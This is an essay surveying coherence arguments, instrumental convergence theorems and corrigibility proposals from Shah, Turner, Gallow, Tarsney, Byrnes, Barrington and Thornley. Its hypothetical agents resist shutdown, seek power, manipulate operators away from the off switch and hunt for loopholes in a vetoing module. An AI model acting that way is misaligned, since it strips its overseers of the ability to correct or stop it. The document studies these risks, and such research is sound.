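Even if we require an agent to rank states rather than histories, any behaviour still fits some ranking. An agent may choose freely among options it ranks as equal, so one that is indifferent between all states can do anything. We could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but then we have to decide how often is too often. A commenter replied that this is less arbitrary than it sounds, because if we draw a reward function at random from any continuous distribution, the chance that two courses of action tie for best is zero.

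Ngo found two more ways to reconcile the traveller's choices with utility maximisation. One is to adjust the traveller's beliefs. Perhaps the traveller expected to find a fortune in each new city. For any finite list of choices, some set of prior beliefs, however odd, would justify them. The other is to notice that the traveller never returns to the same state, because the person who arrives back in San Francisco is older and remembers San Jose. We normally ignore such details, but the theorems don't require an agent to ignore them. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions in his first version and reworked them, but he kept his conclusion that formal coherence is a poor guide to how real agents will behave.

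### Maurice stays at home

Philosophers had already covered much of this. Shah later read Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) and wrote that it contained essentially all the technical content of his own essay.

Dreier was responding to an example of John Broome's, which Filipović (2024) also discusses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet he seems reasonable. The usual solution is to redescribe the outcomes, as Broome did with the Allais tickets, and split "home" into home after turning down Rome and home after turning down mountaineering. This removes the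 circularity, because he now ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

But redescribing the options can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and rank the first highest and the second lowest, Herb's preferences become transitive too. Dreier concluded that nobody can reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour. If a woman chooses X over Y on Monday and Y over Z on Tuesday, Tuesday's Y may not be the same option as Monday's, because it comes at a different time and with a different alternative.

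Dreier tried to solve this by considering preferences that no choice could reveal. We can ask Maurice whether he would prefer home to the mountains if staying at home were as free of cowardice as it is when the alternative is Rome. Nobody can offer him this choice, because offering him home or the mountains makes the mountains the alternative, but he can imagine it. His preferences are transitive if he would prefer home and circular if he wouldn't. Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, by reporting that he likes Fiat-when-offered-against-Renault better than Volkswagen.

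Broome preferred to restrict the splitting of outcomes, counting two as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This deals with Herb, but it requires an account of which preferences are rational, which the axioms don't provide. Filipović thinks every remedy runs into one of two problems. If the agent's own concerns determine which differences count, nearly any pattern of choices passes, because an agent with circular preferences already cares about what it is turning down. If something else determines which differences count, we need a separate theory of what an agent may reasonably care about.

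Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an AI agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. On her account, coherence arguments constrain behaviour in combination with the agent's internal preferences. If Herb really cares only about returns, he is failing by his own standards, even if an observer could explain his choices by a taste for odd comparisons. I think this is right, but it leaves the problem of finding out what an agent's internal preferences are without inferring them from its behaviour.

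### What the agent would have done elsewhere

In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth called it "wildly misleading" to claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility. One of his reasons was that the claim looks weaker once we specify everything a system would do in other circumstances, as we often can for software. A single journey might suit many goals, but a full policy also includes what the traveller would have done from every other starting point.

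This changes nothing by itself, because Shah's U is built from the full policy. It matters only if we also limit what the utility function may rank. *A simple toy coherence theorem* combines the two in a setting where the agent always knows the current state, each action has one certain effect, and only the state at the final step has any value.

Suppose our traveller can move free of charge between any two of the three cities each day for a week, and utility depends only on the city where the week ends. The policy is always to stay put. A traveller who starts in Berkeley stays there even though San Jose is within reach, so if the policy maximises utility, San Jose can't be better than Berkeley. The same reasoning applies to every pair of cities, in both directions, so all three must have equal utility, which makes every other policy optimal too. If we watched only a week that started in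 San Jose, we might wrongly conclude that the traveller wants to end up there.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, a policy forces all the final states to have equal value if and only if its inconsistent choices connect them all, either directly or through a chain (if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, then X ties with Z). The result holds even if nobody offers the agent a bad trade. They also extend it to agents that are only approximately optimal.

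The claim now has content, but nearly all of it comes from the rule that only the final state counts. Wentworth and Lorell note that if we can also choose rewards for earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal again. A commenter found that how the states are described matters just as much. For example, an agent might go to prize room A when it enters a house by the front door and to prize room B when it enters by the side door, although both rooms are open to it each time. This is inconsistent if only the room counts. But if the state includes a record of which door the agent used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different states, so no two routes lead to the same state and the inconsistency disappears.

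Wentworth and Lorell compare coherence to the physics of electric fields. If charges may be anywhere, some arrangement of them will produce any given field, so no field can be ruled out. Far fewer fields are possible in empty space, away from the charges. They argue that coherence similarly constrains an agent when it acts now for the sake of something much later and cares little about what happens on the way. They expect this to hold in more realistic settings, although their proof fails if part of the state is hidden from the agent.

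We have to assume, separately from the theorem, that an AI system will care about distant results in this way and that we know its full policy. Shah agreed that the claim isn't empty once we know what a system would do in other circumstances, but he asked how this could help an argument that starts only from the fact that some future system is intelligent.

### Histories that nobody would tell apart

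The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested a different fix in a comment on Ngo's essay. He read Yudkowsky as talking about agents produced by an optimisation process, such as a training run or natural selection, which tends to remove behaviour that counts as a loss by that process's own standard. Dai therefore proposed grouping histories that no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish, and allowing utility functions to rank only the groups.

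Dai's proposal rules out Shah's function for the twitching robot. No process is likely to treat the twitches left-right-right-left and left-left-right-left differently, so both histories belong to the same group. A permitted function must give them the same utility, so it cannot single out the robot's actual sequence. But a function that gives the whole group of idle-twitching histories the highest utility is still permitted, and the robot maximises it. The proposal therefore removes the most contrived functions but does not show that the robot lacks a utility function.

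It does better with the traveller, at least if the relevant processes track only location and money. The round trip is then equivalent to staying at home and losing $150, so anyone who values money should avoid it. But if a tour company trains AI guides to lead round trips, the training process does distinguish a round trip from staying at home and losing money, so making the trip is again a reasonable goal.

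The grouping thus depends on which optimisation processes exist and what they select for. Ngo answered that if we argue from facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't add much. Dai maintained that his version kept Yudkowsky's claim from being empty, but said he wasn't sure what larger conclusion it supported. Yudkowsky had treated part of this as an empirical question, giving a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation.

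### Resources that the agent does not waste

Wentworth's main answer to Shah was that coherence theorems tacitly assume resources, meaning things the agent would rather have more of, if only to exchange them for something else. We can then infer the agent's other preferences, since it prefers X to Y if it uses up resources to get from Y to X. If the agent could certainly have reached the same state with fewer resources, it has wasted some, and it isn't an expected utility maximiser in the relevant sense.

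The traveller fails if money is the resource, having paid $150 to get back to San Francisco. The twitching robot fails if battery charge is a resource, since it drains its battery without achieving anything. Wentworth also had living things in mind, such as a bacterium that swims around looking for food. Its energy is limited, so the theorems should yield predictions about how it swims, and if those predictions were false, we would learn something about bacteria.

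This assumes that the agent doesn't care how it uses the resource. Someone who lets off fireworks burns gunpowder for its own sake, so an observer who counted gunpowder as a resource would wrongly conclude that they were wasting it. Wentworth accepted that the theorems don't establish this assumption. He thought that instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means, gives a strong reason to expect it to hold for any agent with a large effect on the world. That may well be true, but it makes the reasoning circular for anyone who hoped to use the theorems to show that AI systems will seek resources.

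Shah didn't dispute the bacterium example. He wrote that for a particular system, the limited resources are often easy to identify, and the theorems then have content. He objected to the abstract argument because he thought people using it often brought in resources without acknowledging it. Wentworth called this a fair answer, and the two concluded that they basically agreed. Wentworth still thought that many readers had come away from Shah's essay believing that coherence arguments are harder to apply than they are.

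Shah gave much the same reply to anyone who wanted to restrict the utility function. There may be good reasons to expect AI systems to care about states of the world, for instance because people will want systems that achieve goals. The idea that training would remove strange preferences over histories is another such reason. But once someone adds such a reason, Shah already accepts that the system will be goal-directed, and the theorem adds nothing to the argument. He meant his construction only to show that the extra reason is necessary.

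Shah illustrated this with a universe without chance, where an AI system can predict everything perfectly. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should hold there too. But without chance there are no lotteries to compare, so most of the VNM axioms don't apply. Little besides transitivity remains, and he doubted that anyone could use it to show that an AI system would take over the world.

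## Why maximising over states favours keeping options and resources

In 2012, before Shah's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means help with so many goals that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, a robot that makes paperclips and a robot that sorts mail will both fail at their task if someone unplugs them. This idea, called instrumental convergence, could help predict what an AI system will do without knowing its goal. Omohundro's chess robot is an early example.

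The argument relied mostly on examples like these until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a question of how many of an agent's possible goals make staying switched on the best choice. The answer depends on what the goals rank.

### One robot, counted three ways

Suppose a robot's controller sends one of two commands at each of three steps. The first command either switches the robot off or keeps it on. If the robot stays on, the second command sends it down the left corridor (L) or the right corridor (R), and the third sends it from either corridor to the workshop (X) or the yard (Y). If the first command switches it off, the robot stays in a single state, Off. The controller still sends the other two commands and a log records them, but the robot doesn't move.

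We know nothing about the robot's goal, so we draw a utility for each outcome independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that staying on is best is therefore the share of outcomes the robot can reach by staying on.

| What the utility function ranks | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Chance that staying on is best |
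|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 (Off) | 2 (X, Y) | 2/3 |
| Sequences of states | 1 (Off throughout) | 4 (LX, LY, RX, RY) | 4/5 |
| Sequences of commands | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The robot and the building are the same in every row. Ranking sequences of states strengthens the tendency to stay on, because there are two routes to each room and a random utility function may rank either one highest. Ranking sequences of commands removes the tendency, because the switched-off robot can still produce four different command logs, and a random utility function is as likely to rank one of those highest as one of the four journeys.

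Shah's and Turner's results about utility functions over histories are compatible because they concern different kinds of history. Shah's construction suggests that utility functions predict nothing when they are defined over histories that include the agent's actions. Turner found that when histories contain only what the agent observes, random utility functions over them make agents guard their options even more strongly than utility functions over states do.

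Turner compared both kinds of goal in a slightly larger example. An agent watches a grid of four black-and-white pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions change nothing. Dying leaves one possible final state and surviving leaves 16, so at least 16 out of every 17 variants of a goal about final states favour survival. For goals about the whole sequence of images, dying leaves one possible sequence and surviving leaves about 10^29, so hardly any variants favour dying. But if the goal is about histories that also include the agent's actions, dying and surviving leave the same number of possible histories. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence does not exist in that case, at least when nothing happens by chance, and that the best behaviour for a typical goal would look like random twitching.

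Including actions has this effect only because the log continues after the robot switches off. If the log ended at that point, there would be one sequence of commands with the robot off and four with it on, and staying on would again be best with probability 4/5. One participant in the debate over these results pointed out that the log must keep recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent, which no security camera could do. If we add such a log to the world-state, goals about sequences of states lose the tendency too. In all these cases, the tendency depends on how many outcomes the agent can still choose between, where two outcomes count as different only if its utility function can assign them different utilities.

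### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always sees the full state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent adds up these numbers over time, usually giving less weight to later ones. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better under that reward function.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In a simple case, the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and only long-run reward counts. At a dead end, the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states to settle in, it gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4.

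"Most reward functions" has a technical meaning here, based on shuffling which states get which rewards. If the rewards in the robot example are 10 for Off, 3 for X and 1 for Y, there are six ways to assign them, and staying on is best in the four that put the 10 on X or Y. Most reward functions favour an action over an alternative if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles strictly favour the action as strictly favour the alternative. The result therefore doesn't depend on a uniform distribution. Even if a reward function strongly favours Off, most of its shuffled versions favour staying on.

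This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because it includes an even split, though a further condition rules out even splits for some reward functions. It is also a proportion of shuffled reward functions, not of the goals that engineers are likely to write down or training is likely to produce.

The first main theorem compares two actions. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, with different states playing the same roles, then most reward functions favour the action with more options. The theorem holds however little weight the agent gives to later rewards, but it requires an exact symmetry that few environments have.

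A second theorem applies more widely, to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. This average depends only on where the agent finally settles, and most reward functions lead it to settle in the larger of two similar sets of end states. Being switched off usually puts the agent in a single end state that it can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, if a ghost is waiting on the left, most reward functions make it better to go right and stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

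Turner later worked out how strong the tendency is. If one action gives the agent n separate copies of the options it would have after a second action, at least n/(n+1) of the shuffled reward functions make the first action at least as good as the second. This bound is 2/3 for two copies, 4/5 for four (as in the robot example), and more than 99.9% for a thousand.

But more power does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to three end states or to a second junction that leads directly to only two of them. The first junction gives it more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour unless the third end state has the highest reward.

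If we shuffle the outcomes in a ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms, the new ranking also satisfies them and matches a shuffled utility function. Turner inferred that, when these theorems apply, satisfying the axioms over final states is some evidence that an agent will try to survive and keep its options open, but satisfying them over histories that include actions is not. The axioms are the same in both cases, so the prediction comes from what the agent ranks and from the environment. In *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, Turner emphasised the environment, which often contains many ways for seeking power to be optimal and few ways for it not to be.

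Computer chess is a real example of the same mechanism. Beal and Smith gave a chess program a random evaluation function, which scored positions without regard to who was winning. When the program played against itself, the version that looked further ahead still won consistently. A move that leaves more positions open gives the program more random scores from which to pick the highest, so the deeper search tended to keep its pieces mobile, which also helps to win at chess.

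None of this directly shows that an agent will seek money or raw materials. Wentworth suggested why these might matter by comparing the world to a real-time strategy game. Given enough time, players can build, move or destroy almost any unit or building, but doing so uses resources. Over long periods, a few resource counts therefore determine most of what a player can bring about, and players with different long-term aims will compete for the same resources. This is a claim about how the world works, and it would not hold for an agent that cares only about its next action.

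### An agent with randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines how far this reasoning supports Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires are about complete ways the world might be, including which choices Sia makes. Before the draw, every possible world has the same expected utility, and high and low utilities are equally likely. Learning how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much Sia likes any other.

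Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as to prefer B to A. For example, in a one-off choice between seizing a data centre and dancing, with random desires, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If a single decision offers n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being the best, so each of three acts has at least a 25% chance.

This is consistent with the robot's 2/3 chance of staying on. The robot is as likely to prefer switching off to the workshop as the reverse, and the same is true of the yard. But it switches off only if it prefers that to both the workshop and the yard.

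Gallow finds three biases in what Sia is likely to choose. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one of two worlds on a coin toss has a utility halfway between theirs. Such averages are extreme less often than the utilities of single worlds, so they are less often the highest available. This result depends on the utilities following a bell curve. Gallow points out that this bias might count against some items on Bostrom's list, because an agent may find it hard to predict what it will do after improving its own mind.

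The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose a. Keeping its desires allows two of the three possible outcomes, so if the utilities of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping them is best with probability 2/3, as with the robot's final states. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. That view is compatible with Gallow's calculation, which shows only that many random desires would favour keeping them in a particular decision.

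The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for another, and each day brings a different prize. Sia will probably wait, because it takes today's prize only if it prefers that prize to all the others. Gallow's worlds include Sia's actions, but the bias survives because taking a prize ends the game, so Sia can't go on to issue pointless commands that would even out the number of possible worlds after each choice.

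A bias towards more choices can also lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans start with a round of roulette, so random desires make Sia more likely to play. This seems absurd only if we assume that Sia wants to live, which is the kind of assumption the exercise was meant to avoid.

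Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most people could use a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Sia could also be more likely to wipe out humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do either. Gallow therefore concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

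### When more power is better for any goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of what Gallow rejects. Tarsney also gives the agent a random utility function, but this function ranks only final outcomes. The probability distribution over utility functions must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. Within those limits, it can have any shape.

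Tarsney defines an agent's power in a situation as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If situation A offers every lottery that B offers and some others too, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B. With some idealisation, this applies to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could also have got by surviving and doing nothing. Free information is similar, since an agent that has learned something can still act as though it hadn't.

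Suppose that for any lottery available in B, the agent in A can move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent wants, it can then shift probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It therefore does strictly better in A, and a random agent chooses A with probability 1. Money, energy or computing power might come close to giving an agent this flexibility if they help with every goal.

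Gallow objected that we can make power valuable by definition, if we define it as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything. But birthday candles that require no sacrifice are never a disadvantage either, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney grants that the proofs are elementary but thinks they still matter, because an agent will give something up to gain this kind of power. If A adds options in every direction, any agent that prefers one outcome to another will accept a small enough risk of something it dislikes for a chance of reaching A.

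Real choices are seldom this simple. Most actions open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets an equal chance of the other three. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and the rest get 1/6 each. Consider two agents:

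- An agent that is easy to please assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three. If it rules out the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it boosts a good one, it still has a 1/6 chance of the bad outcome, so its expected utility is 5/6.
- An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. If it rules out a bad outcome, its expected utility is 1/3. If it boosts the good one, it is 1/2.

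To say which situation gives more useful power, we have to know whether the agent is more like the first or the second.

The problem is smaller if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. If future AI systems live among many rivals, as people do now, and seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do. The theory is therefore most informative about the scenarios that worry people most, but it does not show whether an AI system will ever have such a chance at power.

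Power in this sense does not have to come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and all would accept any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents have conflicting goals and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Turner and colleagues left open when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

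Some agents might have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, which designers could also try to instil as a safety measure. Tarsney accepts that we could not then be certain what an agent would do, because the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. But if we know nothing about the agent, an intrinsic liking for power is as likely as an aversion, so the agent might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. This reply works only if we know nothing about what the agent prefers.

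### Goals that nobody drew at random

AI designers do not choose utility functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

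Turner has pointed out another difference between shuffled and real goals. Engineers often build a reward function from a few measurable features, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a charger. Shuffling the rewards among states usually produces a patchwork that no formula in those features could express. So even if most shuffles favour survival, we can't conclude that most goals someone could write down do too.

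Giving more weight to simple utility functions can even reverse the result. When a commenter raised this problem, Shah first replied that a similar theorem would probably still hold, since a shuffled utility function is just the original plus a short instruction for shuffling it. He withdrew this after another commenter pointed out that the instruction has to identify the right shuffle, which may require a description of the whole environment. Suppose the shortest description of a utility function that rewards only Off takes 10 bits, and the versions that reward only X or only Y take 12 bits each. If every extra bit halves the probability, the versions for X and Y are each a quarter as likely as the one for Off. The robot then switches off with probability

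1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

These bit counts are invented, and different counts would favour staying on. To predict what an agent with a simple utility function will do, we need to know which utility functions are simple, and we can't learn that from the theorems.

Another objection is that AI systems do not follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues raise this themselves, and point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In one example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach two places, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one exact action, out of more actions than the agent could ever try. So although an optimal policy has more options on the right, an agent that learns by trial and error has more on the left. They suggest measuring power by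 the best policy an agent knows, and they expect their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, though they haven't proved this.

Turner later became much more critical of this work. By 2023 Turner still considered the result about observation histories mathematically correct, but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because it treats reward as the agent's goal, whereas in training reward mostly adjusts the system's behaviour. Follow-up work dropped the assumption of optimal policies and treated rewards more realistically. Turner has also rejected the popular idea that instrumental convergence is purely a fact about which plans work and so requires no assumptions about AI psychology. Seizing a power station may serve many different goals, but an AI system will do it only if its way of choosing plans favours this one, which depends partly on whether training has made it care about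 outcomes.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the more basic point that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow and Tarsney have one because they assume that the agent maximises expected utility. If a system doesn't maximise expected utility, we need some other reason to conclude that it will take an action that would help it achieve its goal.

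## Preferences about how results are reached, and whether they reduce the risk

People often care about how a result is reached as well as the result itself. Someone who has promised to visit a friend in hospital may go even if staying at work would do more good. An AI system with a random goal about final states tends to have a reason to stay switched on, so several researchers have asked whether AI systems would be safer with preferences about their conduct, such as a preference for letting people switch them off or for never doing certain kinds of things.

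### Any other kind of preference

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) asked how an AI system could be corrigible. He used the term narrowly, for a system that lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and neither presses the switch itself nor talks anyone else into pressing it. He suspected that no system with preferences purely about future states would behave this way.

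Someone with a preference about future states, in his sense, judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, usually long after. If the restaurant customer in Yudkowsky's essay has only preferences of this kind, then repeatedly paying a cent to swap pizzas in a circle is a waste of money. As with Ngo's round trip, the money may not be wasted if the customer cares about what happens along the way. Byrnes imagined a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

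Byrnes first called preferences like this customer's "preferences over trajectories". The phrase confused commenters, so he changed it to "any other kind of preference". One commenter had objected that preferences over trajectories are still about consequences in the physical world, and that Turner had found that they favour power-seeking even more strongly than preferences over states do.

The same commenter thought that corrigibility depends on what would happen if someone pressed the switch, not only on what does happen. Suppose a system most prefers histories in which nobody presses the switch, then those in which someone presses it and the system shuts down, and least prefers those in which someone presses it and nothing happens. This system would shut down if someone pressed the switch, but it does best by persuading its operators never to press it. Byrnes replied that a ranking could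 also penalise histories in which the system manipulates people. That would work only if the system had the right concept of manipulation.

Byrnes's own proposal was a paperclip maker with both kinds of preference. It scores many plans on how well they fit the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and, separately, the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines each plan's two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan with the highest combined score. We can still describe this system as maximising a utility function, but the function ranks whole courses of events.

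The word "remain" is important because a system that only wanted humans to end up in control could take power now and hand it back much later. That plan fits "the humans will remain in control" badly.

How the two scores are combined matters just as much. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10 and the AI maximises their average. Seizing every steel mill in the country might score 10 for paperclips and 0 for control, an average of 5. Running an ordinary factory might score 4 and 9, an average of 6.5, so the AI would choose the factory. But if the paperclip score instead counts paperclips in millions, seizing the mills might score 1,000, and a control score of at most 10 could not make up the difference.

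Byrnes regarded his proposal as a sketch and raised several objections to it. The system has to learn what "in control" means, and the concept may break down in situations unlike any it has seen, which he called a hard, unsolved problem. The system might also rewrite itself to drop the second preference, though he thought a plan to do so would score very badly on human control. And it would make fewer paperclips than a system that cared only about paperclips. He accepted this drawback as unavoidable, and noted that people have both kinds of preference and have still invented rocket engines.

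### A trader that makes only legal trades

An online essay from May 2026 uses a trading system to argue that preferences about actions need not make a system much less competitive. Start with a reference trader that cares only about profit. Then build a second trader with this utility function for each step:

- If the reference trader would make a legal trade, the second trader gets 1 for copying it and 0 for anything else.
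- If the reference trader would make an illegal trade, the second trader gets 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else.

This applies Shah's method for fitting a utility function to any policy, but to a policy that somebody might want. The second trader makes the same trades as the first wherever the law allows. Developers could build it by training a profit-seeker and then training an imitator that leaves out the illegal trades, which might roughly double the cost of training. This training process doesn't help if the profit-seeker is so capable that it does serious harm before anyone can copy it. Legality is also harder to teach than profit, because traders know their profits every day but a court may take years to rule on a trade.

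If the trader adds up its points over future steps, this utility function has the same flaw as Shah's recipe when a run can end early. The trader would lose one point by disabling the off switch but could then keep earning points, so it has a reason to break the rules once. We could avoid this by making the trader consider only the current step, or by giving it 0 points for every step after its first violation.

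A chess program avoids the problem because its programmers let it submit only legal moves, so it can play superhumanly well without trying to hack its opponent's computer. This approach suits games with few rules, but a commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that anyone could program corrigibility into a system's list of available actions in the same way, because there are more ways to undermine an off switch as the system's plans become more sophisticated.

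### Acts that no benefit can justify

The paperclip maker may give up human control if the other score is high enough. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes constraints that no amount of value can outweigh. Part of the argument is that if an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it's far more likely that something has gone wrong with the system than that we would want it to go ahead. A ban on such acts would therefore improve its behaviour, even if one could in principle be for the best.

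Barrington applies the same idea to the off switch. Earlier researchers tried to design a system that would be exactly indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch, which is very hard to achieve. A system with absolute constraints can prefer to stay on, as long as it has duties not to interfere with the switch and to comply when someone presses it.

Risk is a difficulty because almost any act has some small chance of breaking a rule. In Barrington's model, the agent calculates each act's expected violation of its duties and rounds the result. It picks the act with the best rounded figure and uses expected value only to break ties. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. An act with a 1% chance of killing someone has an expected violation of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take that risk if the act's expected value is high enough.

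An agent like this does not maximise expected utility. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is first in line, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would somehow lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is first, pulling the trigger would only scare her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

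Ronnie would have to refuse to pull the trigger if he knew that the loaded chamber was first, because no benefit justifies a certain killing. He would also refuse if he knew that it wasn't, because he would have no reason to scare Amber. But when he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk to zero, and the chance of preventing many deaths then breaks the tie in favour of pulling the trigger. For an expected utility maximiser, an act that is worse in both cases must be worse overall, so no utility function over these four outcomes fits Ronnie. A utility function over histories that include his actions would still fit him, as one does for any policy.

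Rounding also lets small risks add up. A 4% risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so an agent could take 25 such risks with different people and expect to kill one of them. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. The agent would then need to keep an honest record of its past risks.

To train such a system, developers could punish it for taking unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. For example, they would punish it for prescribing a painkiller that has a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient survives and the headache goes away. Barrington argues that this gives the system no incentive to abandon its constraints, because breaking them never earns more reward. Alternatively, developers could train two modules, one that proposes acts and one that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. But the first module would have an incentive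 to find acts that the second fails to recognise as dangerous. Barrington accepts that a system with duties will look for loopholes in them, so developers would have to specify the duties precisely and make sure the system really learned them.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) tries to avoid relying on complicated concepts such as control or manipulation. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A history includes the agent's actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer a ten-step history with more paperclips to one with fewer, but it has no preference between any ten-step history and any twenty-step history, however many paperclips each contains.

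Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. One objection is that an agent without a preference about when it is shut down might resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when someone will shut it down. Whether or not it resists, it could be shut down early or late, so it is choosing between lotteries over the same possible shutdown times, and it can have preferences between those.

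He illustrates this with an agent that wants only paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of late shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |

Resisting costs one paperclip's worth of effort whenever the shutdown comes. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists anyway, since it expects

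0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

paperclips from resisting and only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips if shutdown is early (1 against 0) and more if it is late (3 against 2), so it allows shutdown.

The proof that such agents never resist starts from the lack of preference between lengths and extends it from single histories to lotteries, with the help of three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet. It then needs these assumptions:

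- If the agent lacks a preference between some outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Thornley compares this to a customer who doesn't mind which ice cream a spinning wheel picks, and who therefore won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
- When there are several options, the agent never chooses one if it prefers another that is available.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one.

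Thornley proves that, under a few more conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of each length. Its preferences among histories of the same length must satisfy the VNM axioms, and they need a common scale so that the agent can weigh a gain at one length against a loss at another. The proof also uses transitivity and a weak form of independence. The agent then acts as if it were certain that it can't influence when it will be shut down. So although its preferences have gaps, we may still be able to predict its choices from a utility function and that one false belief.

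This agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it manages a user's bank account and can either take $1 now or invest for a return of $3 later. If it gives both lengths equal weight, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

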